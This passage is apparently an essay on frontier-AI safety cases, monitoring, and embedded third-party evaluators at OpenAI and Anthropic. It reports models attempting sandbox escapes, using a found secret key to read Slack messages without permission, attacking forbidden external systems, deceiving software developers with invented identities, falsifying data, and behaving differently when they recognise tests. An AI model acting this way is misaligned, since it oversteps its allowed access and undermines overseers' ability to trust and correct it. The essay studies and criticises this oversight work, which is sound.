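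| The sandbox nearly always holds | How often human experts and other models get out | Whether M could find a way out that they missed |
| Monitors catch an attempt in time | How many staged attempts they catch, and how quickly | Whether a real attempt would look like a staged one |
| An attack would rarely kill many people | How well M attacks copies of real systems | How well real hospitals would cope |

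OpenAI can test how quickly it responds to a concern about a model, but whether that is quick enough depends on what the model could do in the meantime. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of someone giving the order. Even if OpenAI meets these targets, the model could have an hour to act before anyone gives that order.

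The company also has to combine the premises. It might estimate a 1 in 2 chance that M tries to break out, a 1 in 100 chance that the sandbox fails, a 1 in 20 chance that the monitors fail, and a 1 in 100 chance that the attack kills 50 people. Multiplying these gives 1 in 400,000, well within the limit. But a model skilful enough to escape the sandbox may also be good at avoiding monitors. If it would avoid them half the time, the risk rises to 1 in 40,000, which exceeds the limit even before counting any other route.

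Nuclear engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards at once. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami left only one of the plant's thirteen emergency diesel generators able to supply power. Having many generators gave less protection than it had seemed to, because the same wave could reach nearly all of them.

Finally, someone has to decide whether the argument is good enough. OpenAI proposed a procedure for this on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which developers reward a model for good results, continues. Staff would write down their dissents, partly by imagining how the run might go wrong, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make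 training AI models safer* adds that OpenAI recommends tamper-proof records of what agents do, and notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not internal use or release.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubts that even the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count any attempt by a model to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. He is right to count these attempts, because a blocked attempt is still evidence against the first premise in the table.

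### Inability, safeguards and disposition

Developers usually argue that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it isn't disposed to cause it. The breakout example uses all three.

The most reassuring finding, if true, is that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model that can't write working attack software won't take down a hospital, whatever its goals and however poor the sandbox. But testers can show that a model has an ability with one successful attack, and inability is harder to show because even a hundred failures may mean only that they gave the model the wrong tools.

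This argument from inability also stops working as models improve. OpenAI can't use it to show that GPT-6 Astra is safe from misuse or misbehavior in hacking, because the model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The argument is also becoming less useful for AI research, now that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to improve AI as High.

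Safeguards don't require anyone to trust the model, and a company can test them by attacking them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that teams of the company's strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach. The results of these attacks are much better evidence of whether the safeguards work than a diagram of the network. But a model in training could become more capable than the models that tested its sandbox. Safeguards also get looser as a model becomes useful, because employees want it to read their messages, change their code and look things up online.

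A good disposition would still protect people after a model became too capable for its sandbox to contain, but it is the hardest of the three to establish. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, is examining this question at OpenAI through four claims, listed in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' controls, strong tests don't provoke subversion, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim supports the two before it, because finding no subversion would be weak evidence if testers couldn't detect it.

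Anthropic argued from both inability and disposition in an October 2025 pilot report on sabotage. It was moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected, and it judged the overall risk very low but not negligible. Both claims are harder to make about newer models. Anthropic has since disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. Trying to escape in a test is far from sabotaging a company, but Anthropic can't simply assume that such a model would stay contained.

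During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's disposition, it depends mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. After release, it depends mainly on alignment, the degree to which the model acts as people intend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer. This order makes sense, but it means that after release, when the most people are exposed, OpenAI depends most on the premise that is hardest to establish, that the model is aligned.

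### What the tests of GPT-6 Astra established

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on testing the model, contains a lot of evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the largest exercise, OpenAI used a simulation to replay 54,218 tasks from its employees' past coding work. Its monitor flagged 34 actions by Astra and 73 by Sol as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would probably not expect them and would strongly object. In one case, Astra was asked to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a secret key and used it to read Slack messages without permission.

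The monitor found no case of either model acting as part of a broader plan against people's intentions. That is encouraging, but even if a perfect monitor found no such plans in 54,218 representative tasks, we could be 95% confident only that they occur in fewer than about 1 in 18,000 tasks. If employees gave Astra a million tasks, 55 might still involve such a plan.

The comparison with Sol also can't show that Astra is safe enough. If a company halves the rate of serious misbehaviour but doubles the model's use, the total amount of serious misbehaviour stays the same. Astra is also better at hacking than Sol, so each failure could do more damage.

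OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the simulation by reading the reasoning that each model writes while it works. It concedes that Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable guide than Sol's, so some of the improvement may be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed. But OpenAI found Astra's misbehaviour easier to detect than Sol's from actions alone, and says that highly destructive actions would often be obvious without the reasoning.

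In another test, run after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave Sol and Astra extremely hard hacking tasks and a tempting shortcut through a system they weren't supposed to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world.

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped to investigate the attack, was not encouraged by the sudden fall. According to the AI publication Transformer, he said it suggested "whack-a-mole", with OpenAI fixing specific behaviours but not their causes.

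Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute give his view some support. The institute put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking tests in which it seemed to have internet access by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, compared with 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly prohibited internet access. It wrote malicious code for other people's software and invented identities to deceive the software's developers.

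Clear instructions therefore helped a lot, but a company using thousands of agents can't count on every instruction being clear. The institute cautioned that models may recognise a test and behave differently in it, and Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the tests would be much weaker evidence about how it behaves in real use. However, the institute notes that other companies' models had wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated before real security incidents. In a separate set of tests, it found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

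In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because Apollo had only three days for testing and Astra showed so many signs of recognising tests.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these reservations alongside its claims. It judged the alignment results strong enough to release Astra despite the decline in monitoring. That may have been a reasonable risk, but the evidence supports a comparison with Sol much better than any limit on the chance of catastrophe.

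OpenAI also didn't say clearly what would change its mind. At the launch, Pachocki said that the company wouldn't accept a decline in its ability to monitor alignment "beyond a certain level" and would hold back scaling if necessary. Transformer noted that he didn't specify the level. OpenAI's next system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of recognising tests. OpenAI released it anyway, and without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether the company came close to one.

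### Cotra's argument for public evidence

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" developers' safety. Auditors check a company's accounts against settled rules, but AI safety has no such rules. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Good scores on safety tests may show only that training taught the model to do well on those tests. Most of what companies say about the risk is also too general to prove or disprove.

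Cotra therefore wants investigators to produce new evidence. They should form hypotheses about how a model might be dangerous, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but wouldn't have to accept their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

She gives three reasons for publishing. Competitors can learn which precautions work in enough detail to copy them, which is hard to do privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, can join the argument. Readers can judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to choose friendly ones.

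The Astra system card supports her case. If OpenAI had published only its conclusion that Astra was better aligned, readers couldn't have compared its test with the British one, or noticed that the measure of alignment depended partly on written reasoning. OpenAI seems to partly agree, since it calls for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

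The companies haven't agreed on basic measurements, though. On the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed requiring developers to prove their safeguards adequate each time a model was about to cross a set level of ability. OpenAI suggested setting the levels mainly by how well a model predicts text, but outsiders still can't check those scores or compare them between companies. Pachocki admits the scores also don't reflect some kinds of improvement.

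### What developers have good reason to keep secret

Publishing everything would be dangerous. A full account of how a model broke into a power company would help future attackers, and a description of a monitor's weak points would help people misuse the model. Publishing every test question would also let developers train their models to pass, which Cotra wants to avoid.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest that AI companies share different information with different groups. Only governments would receive details of how a company builds its models and which training runs it is planning. Governments would also see its safety tests, incidents, near misses and safeguards, as would other developers that shared their own and independent experts who could keep the material secure. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap,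 since a method of aligning a model may also be a commercial secret.

Their scheme would protect dangerous details better than open publication, but by itself it would make the public rely on experts whose reasoning people couldn't examine. Cotra doesn't demand complete openness either. Her team described its methods in the Hugging Face report but didn't publish its prompts or code.

A sensible rule would be to publish what readers need to judge the argument and withhold what would help someone carry out an attack. The public can know how many times a model escaped, under what conditions, and which staff objected to continuing, without learning how it got out. Companies will be tempted to claim that embarrassing facts would help attackers, so it matters who decides what to redact.

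Public evidence also takes time to improve the science. Cotra's argument leaves open what a developer should do now if it is ready to train a model but has no reliable way to limit the risk.

### Lessons from aircraft and nuclear plants

In other dangerous industries, operators have to wait if evidence of safety is missing. A manufacturer has to show regulators that an airliner is safe before it carries passengers, and a British nuclear operator needs an adequate safety case before it can run a reactor.

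OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the alarm on 27 June. Under the company's new monitoring rule, staff now have to pause unless they can show that an alarm is false. The same burden of proof should apply to the larger decisions to train or deploy a model.

Critics of this comparison can fairly say that aviation has much better evidence. Regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Test flights alone couldn't establish that, because they would have to run for about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for a single plane. Engineers instead establish it from the known failure rates of parts, the backups for those parts, and decades of accident records. AI developers have no list of a model's parts and their failure rates, and each new generation may behave in ways the last one didn't.

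David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's frontier launches before he resigned, thinks the company should work more like a nuclear plant or a busy airport, with enough layers of protection to survive one person's mistake. He argues that its habit of releasing models and learning from what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures".

A required safety case can also make people overconfident. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. The manufacturer had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

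The people at AI companies who prepare the case that a model is safe usually hope to use it, so they have an incentive to argue towards the answer they want. A few months without a disaster can also make them complacent. The best protection is to have someone else look for flaws in the argument, with a real chance of stopping the project and more than three days with the model.

If developers had to meet aviation's standard before doing anything, they might never train another frontier model. But they can often show that a more limited use is safe. A company that can't show that a model is safe for every employee to use online may be able to show that twenty researchers can safely use it for a month on a network with no outside connection. The researchers could use that month to gather evidence for a wider trial. If the company can't show that even limited use is safe, it shouldn't use the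 model yet.

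## How outside evaluators check a developer from within

To find the flaws in a developer's safety argument, an outsider needs to see roughly what the developer's own staff see. People who test a finished model for a few days can run good experiments, but they will probably never hear about an engineer's earlier doubts, while an embedded evaluator might. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, and have since offered quite different arrangements.

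### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Under the plan in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators examine safety information that the company won't release and publish their conclusions about the risks.

Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators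 may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share it when a question depends on it. The six work separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers with other projects at Anthropic can't see their findings.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can insist on redactions, but only in narrow categories that it set in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covered. This helps because readers can be more cautious about a conclusion when they know some of the evidence for it is missing.

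Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Who decides what to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can challenge | None announced |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | As in the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the material on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic may give it more access afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

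### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI announced its own arrangement a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, and thezvi sets out their terms:

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with a second assessment not yet settled |
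| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These assessors can see things outside testers usually can't, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. But they have far less access than employees do. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee who thinks her managers are hiding something would therefore have to let the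 company know she wanted to talk.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. This stops rumours from appearing as findings, and Apollo may tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. However, a company has most reason to refuse when the information is true and embarrassing.

None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour and wanted to analyse internal incidents, but OpenAI agreed to less. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired said the structure would make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why they were negotiating over access at all when Altman had already promised it. The three may not be neutral witnesses, having just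 lost their jobs, but the terms Apollo published support much of their criticism. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects these relationships to deepen.

Narrow access can still be useful for a narrow question. According to METR's list of its publications, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks this autumn attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and they found several new weaknesses. METR had done much the same at Anthropic in March. Evaluators can show that a monitoring system fails without reading everyone's messages, but they need much wider access to find out whether managers ignored its warnings when it worked.

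Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly what it couldn't examine as an essential part of the agreement. That is a sensible priority for a pilot, because if Apollo reports that it found no sabotage but could speak to only twelve people, readers can judge how far to trust the finding.

The other American developers have made less specific promises. Google, Meta and xAI, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, a one-page voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation but does not specify how to carry it out. Earlier in the year, Google and Meta also took part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in a METR pilot that assessed the risks from their internal models.

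### The dispute over who may publish

In September, Anthropic's Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

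By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position. It told Reuters that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it didn't want the right to approve whole reports and redacted only confidential information. The final terms for METR are close to what Amodei had promised, but the terms for Anthropic's first tier are not.

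A company with the right to approve evaluators' reports can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators write eight reports, four favourable and four unfavourable, and the company blocks two of the unfavourable ones. The public sees four favourable reports and two unfavourable ones, and concludes that two thirds of the evaluators' findings were reassuring, when only half were. Even if the company blocks nothing, evaluators may soften a report because they know it needs approval.

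The fear of leaks is partly justified, though. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. An evaluator with access to several developers would be an attractive target for spies, so it makes sense for evaluators to work on the developer's premises and machines. They can do this without the developer controlling their conclusions.

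More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. But the information that best shows how dangerous a company's research has become may also be what its competitors most want to know, and that problem would remain even if companies accepted all of these requests.

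### METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress

METR ran into that problem in another project at Anthropic. The two organisations began planning it earlier in the year, and METR carried it out between 12 August and 29 October, overlapping with the embedded team's first weeks. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the project "is separate from the embedded third-party evaluators", though he thinks it shows why evaluators are a good idea.

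METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. If a company's models help to build better ones, its safety researchers could have less and less time to keep up. METR's team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and conducted about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team also studied data on training, computing power, staff numbers, the use of AI and the test results of unreleased models.

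The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

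METR's estimate depends on which models it includes. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it also includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so outsiders who looked only at Anthropic's products would have missed much of the evidence.

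Different analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives only 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80%, but stresses how uncertain this is. Human researchers still direct the work and mainly use AI as an assistant. In informal polls, staff who used the strongest internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered quickly and a company doesn't necessarily move faster just because each employee does. A researcher who writes code twelve times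 as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

The index could exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster. But the acceleration could increase as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it isn't confident of this.

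Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. That uncertainty gives other experts an even stronger reason to want to see the evidence.

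McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the evidence was commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second concern is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but Anthropic could still let another evaluator or a government laboratory see the full version and say publicly whether it agrees with METR. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic's redactions removed the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public has a number and an explanation for the past year but has to take the forecast for the next year largely on trust.

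### What Anthropic had said in August

Anthropic had already claimed in its public August risk report that AI had significantly boosted its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with a private version of the same report. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and judged it more likely to be too high than too low, then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

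METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's overall judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

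The November figure doesn't prove that Anthropic's August statement was false. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic was comparing its speed with how fast it would have been without AI, whereas METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. We can roughly convert one into the other. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI has made Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The two ends of METR's interval give 1.4 and 2.1, so Anthropic may have been right that the factor was below two.

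Still, "not yet by a factor of 2" sounds much more comfortable than "probably just under two, and possibly over". A reader of the public version could not have told how close the estimate was. The difference could also affect what Anthropic has to do, because its Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". After reading her colleagues' assessment, Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy.

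This is a good example of what outsiders can achieve when they see a company's private documents, since nobody with only the public report could have found the discrepancy. But they found it late. METR's review came about twelve weeks after the risk report, and at 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in over five months.

### Who selects, pays, admits and dismisses the evaluators

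One reason to doubt METR's independence is that Anthropic chose it, and a company might not invite an evaluator it expected to be harsh. METR also has professional ties to OpenAI, another company it evaluates. It began as part of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, has now joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Few people understand these models well enough to assess them, and many of those who do have worked together.

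Friendships could make evaluators too kind to people they know, and shared beliefs could make them too ready to see danger. METR's team reportedly hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, which is reassuring because it suggests the team wasn't simply confirming what it already thought. Anthropic answers that it needs evaluators with real expertise, including an understanding of how a model can fake good behaviour in a test. That is fair, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic should choose them.

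METR does well on financial independence. It takes no payment for risk assessments and is funded by donations, including commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute among METR's funders. However, the companies give METR access to models and free tokens, the units in which they bill for model use. METR says it uses these for evaluations, research and engineering, so losing them would hurt its work.

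Some other evaluators have bigger conflicts of interest. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no shares in it and don't depend on it financially. Yet Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture, which owns the evaluator Faculty, have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing safeguards together. Faculty's chief executive told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical, and he may well mean it, but Accenture has a lot to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic. Goodfire is helping OpenAI's researchers while it assesses their models, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

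A developer's control over access is a more serious problem for METR. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI deserves credit for eventually supplying them, but if it had refused, the investigators could have done little except report the refusal.

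The developer can also choose not to invite an evaluator back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. METR explains in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected how hard it fought redactions. It sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim, and it had offered companies a "silent exit" from the pilot. METR and Redwood also admitted that fear of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced their judgement when they wrote and edited the Hugging Face report.

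METR's candour about this makes it more trustworthy, and it has published conclusions that companies might have preferred to keep quiet. In May, for example, METR (2026) published an external review of Anthropic's case that automated research posed little risk, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The November assessment corrected Anthropic's public account two weeks before the company's stock-market listing, but it is a less demanding test of METR's independence than it seems, because many investors would be pleased to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast. It would be harder for METR to announce that a finished model wasn't safe enough to sell.

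Six people also can't look at everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that they will spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents. His company sells security services, so he has some interest in calling for more auditing, but he is probably right that readers should treat the first results as a sample.

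### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station permanently inside large banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so the examiners work on site to try to notice dangerous bets before the public has to pay for them. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

The biggest difference between METR's team and bank examiners is legal power. METR's team can only write a report. An American national bank can't choose its examiners, refuse to let them in or dismiss them. The examiners can question its officers under oath, and anyone who lies to them may go to prison. If they find an unsafe practice, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it and remove the executives responsible.

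Krell also points out that big banks get far more examiners. In 2012, one regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had about 65 examiners working inside JPMorgan Chase. But JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees, so METR has far more people per Anthropic employee than the regulator had examiners per JPMorgan employee. More examiners also help only if some of them are looking in the right place, and those 65 didn't prevent a handful of traders in London from losing about $6 billion that year.

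Legal powers don't help much either if nobody uses them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. Examiners can also grow too close to the people they supervise. In 2009, a confidential review of the New York Fed, led by David Beim of Columbia University, found that its staff had often deferred to the banks. Regulators rotate examiners partly for this reason, and METR could rotate its six too.

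METR can publish its findings, which makes its arrangement better than bank supervision in one respect. Outsiders can see whether METR was too lenient, at least where Anthropic hasn't redacted the evidence. Bank regulators normally keep examination reports secret, because a bad one could cause a bank run. An evaluator with both the bank examiners' powers and METR's freedom to publish would be stronger than either.

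### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

We have unusually good evidence about what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. The state required heavily polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit, but each factory hired its own auditor. An auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client.

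The researchers took 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- **Random assignment:** The factories no longer chose their auditors.
- **Central payment:** Auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund, whatever they reported.
- **Back-checks:** Other technicians returned to some factories soon afterwards and repeated some of the measurements.

In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

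Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the tiny particles in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest improvement that came mostly from the worst polluters.

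Back-checks can be effective even if they cover only a small share of the work. Suppose technicians repeat a random fifth of an auditor's measurements. An auditor who falsifies one reading has an 80% chance of getting away with it, but one who falsifies ten has only about an 11% chance of getting away with all of them (0.8^10).

The experiment tested these changes together, so we can't tell exactly how much each one contributed. It also doesn't show that METR's reports are false. METR doesn't take fees from Anthropic, so it lacks the Gujarat auditors' main reason to lie. But access could influence evaluators the way fees influenced those auditors, because an evaluator that offends a developer may lose access it can't get anywhere else.

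Pollution is also much easier to measure. Technicians using the same equipment should get similar readings from a chimney, but even honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model's odd behaviour shows a dangerous goal. Back-checks would therefore work best on factual parts of an assessment, such as how many incidents occurred or whether staff paused a test when they should have.

### What a stronger arrangement would need

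The following table compares the three systems.

| | METR at Anthropic | US bank examiners | Gujarat's new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who selects the evaluator?** | Anthropic | The regulator | Chance |
| **Who pays?** | Donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | Banks, through compulsory fees | A common fund |
| **Who admits the evaluator?** | Anthropic | The law | The law |
| **Who can end the work?** | Anthropic, since no law keeps METR there | The regulator | The regulator |
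| **Who sees the findings?** | The public, after redactions | The bank and the regulator | The regulator |

A stronger arrangement would take the first four decisions away from the developer. Someone else should choose the evaluators from a list of qualified organisations, and a developer should be able to reject one only for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest. There may be too few good evaluators to choose purely at random, but each developer could at least get a different team every year or two.

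All the developers could pay into a common fund, which would also buy the evaluators' tokens. This would be cheap for them. A thousandth of the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its listing is $81 million, more than METR raised from its donors in six months.

The agreement should run for a fixed term and set out the evaluators' access in advance, including private conversations with any employee who wants to talk. The developer should be able to end it early only if an independent arbitrator finds a serious breach, such as a leak. Departing evaluators should always be free to explain why they left, so that a developer can't end the agreement quietly.

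The same arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions within a few weeks. A second team should also see the unredacted evidence and repeat a randomly chosen part of the work. In November, this would have let readers learn whether other experts drew the same conclusions from the evidence that Anthropic removed. It would also let more people see valuable secrets, so the second team should work on the developer's machines too.

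More access won't protect anyone if the developer can ignore what the evaluators find. The factories in Gujarat had a reason to clean up because accurate reports went to a regulator that could fine them or shut them down. Anthropic has no comparable reason to fear a METR report. It could create such a reason by asking METR to publish, before the January training run, whether the evidence supports going ahead, and by promising to wait if METR says it doesn't.

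## How ownership, law and liability can bind a developer

Owners, directors, employees, regulators and courts can sometimes make an AI developer wait, which METR couldn't do even if Anthropic promised to wait for its verdict. How much their power protects the public depends on who can make the company stop, what evidence they need, and who can take that power away.

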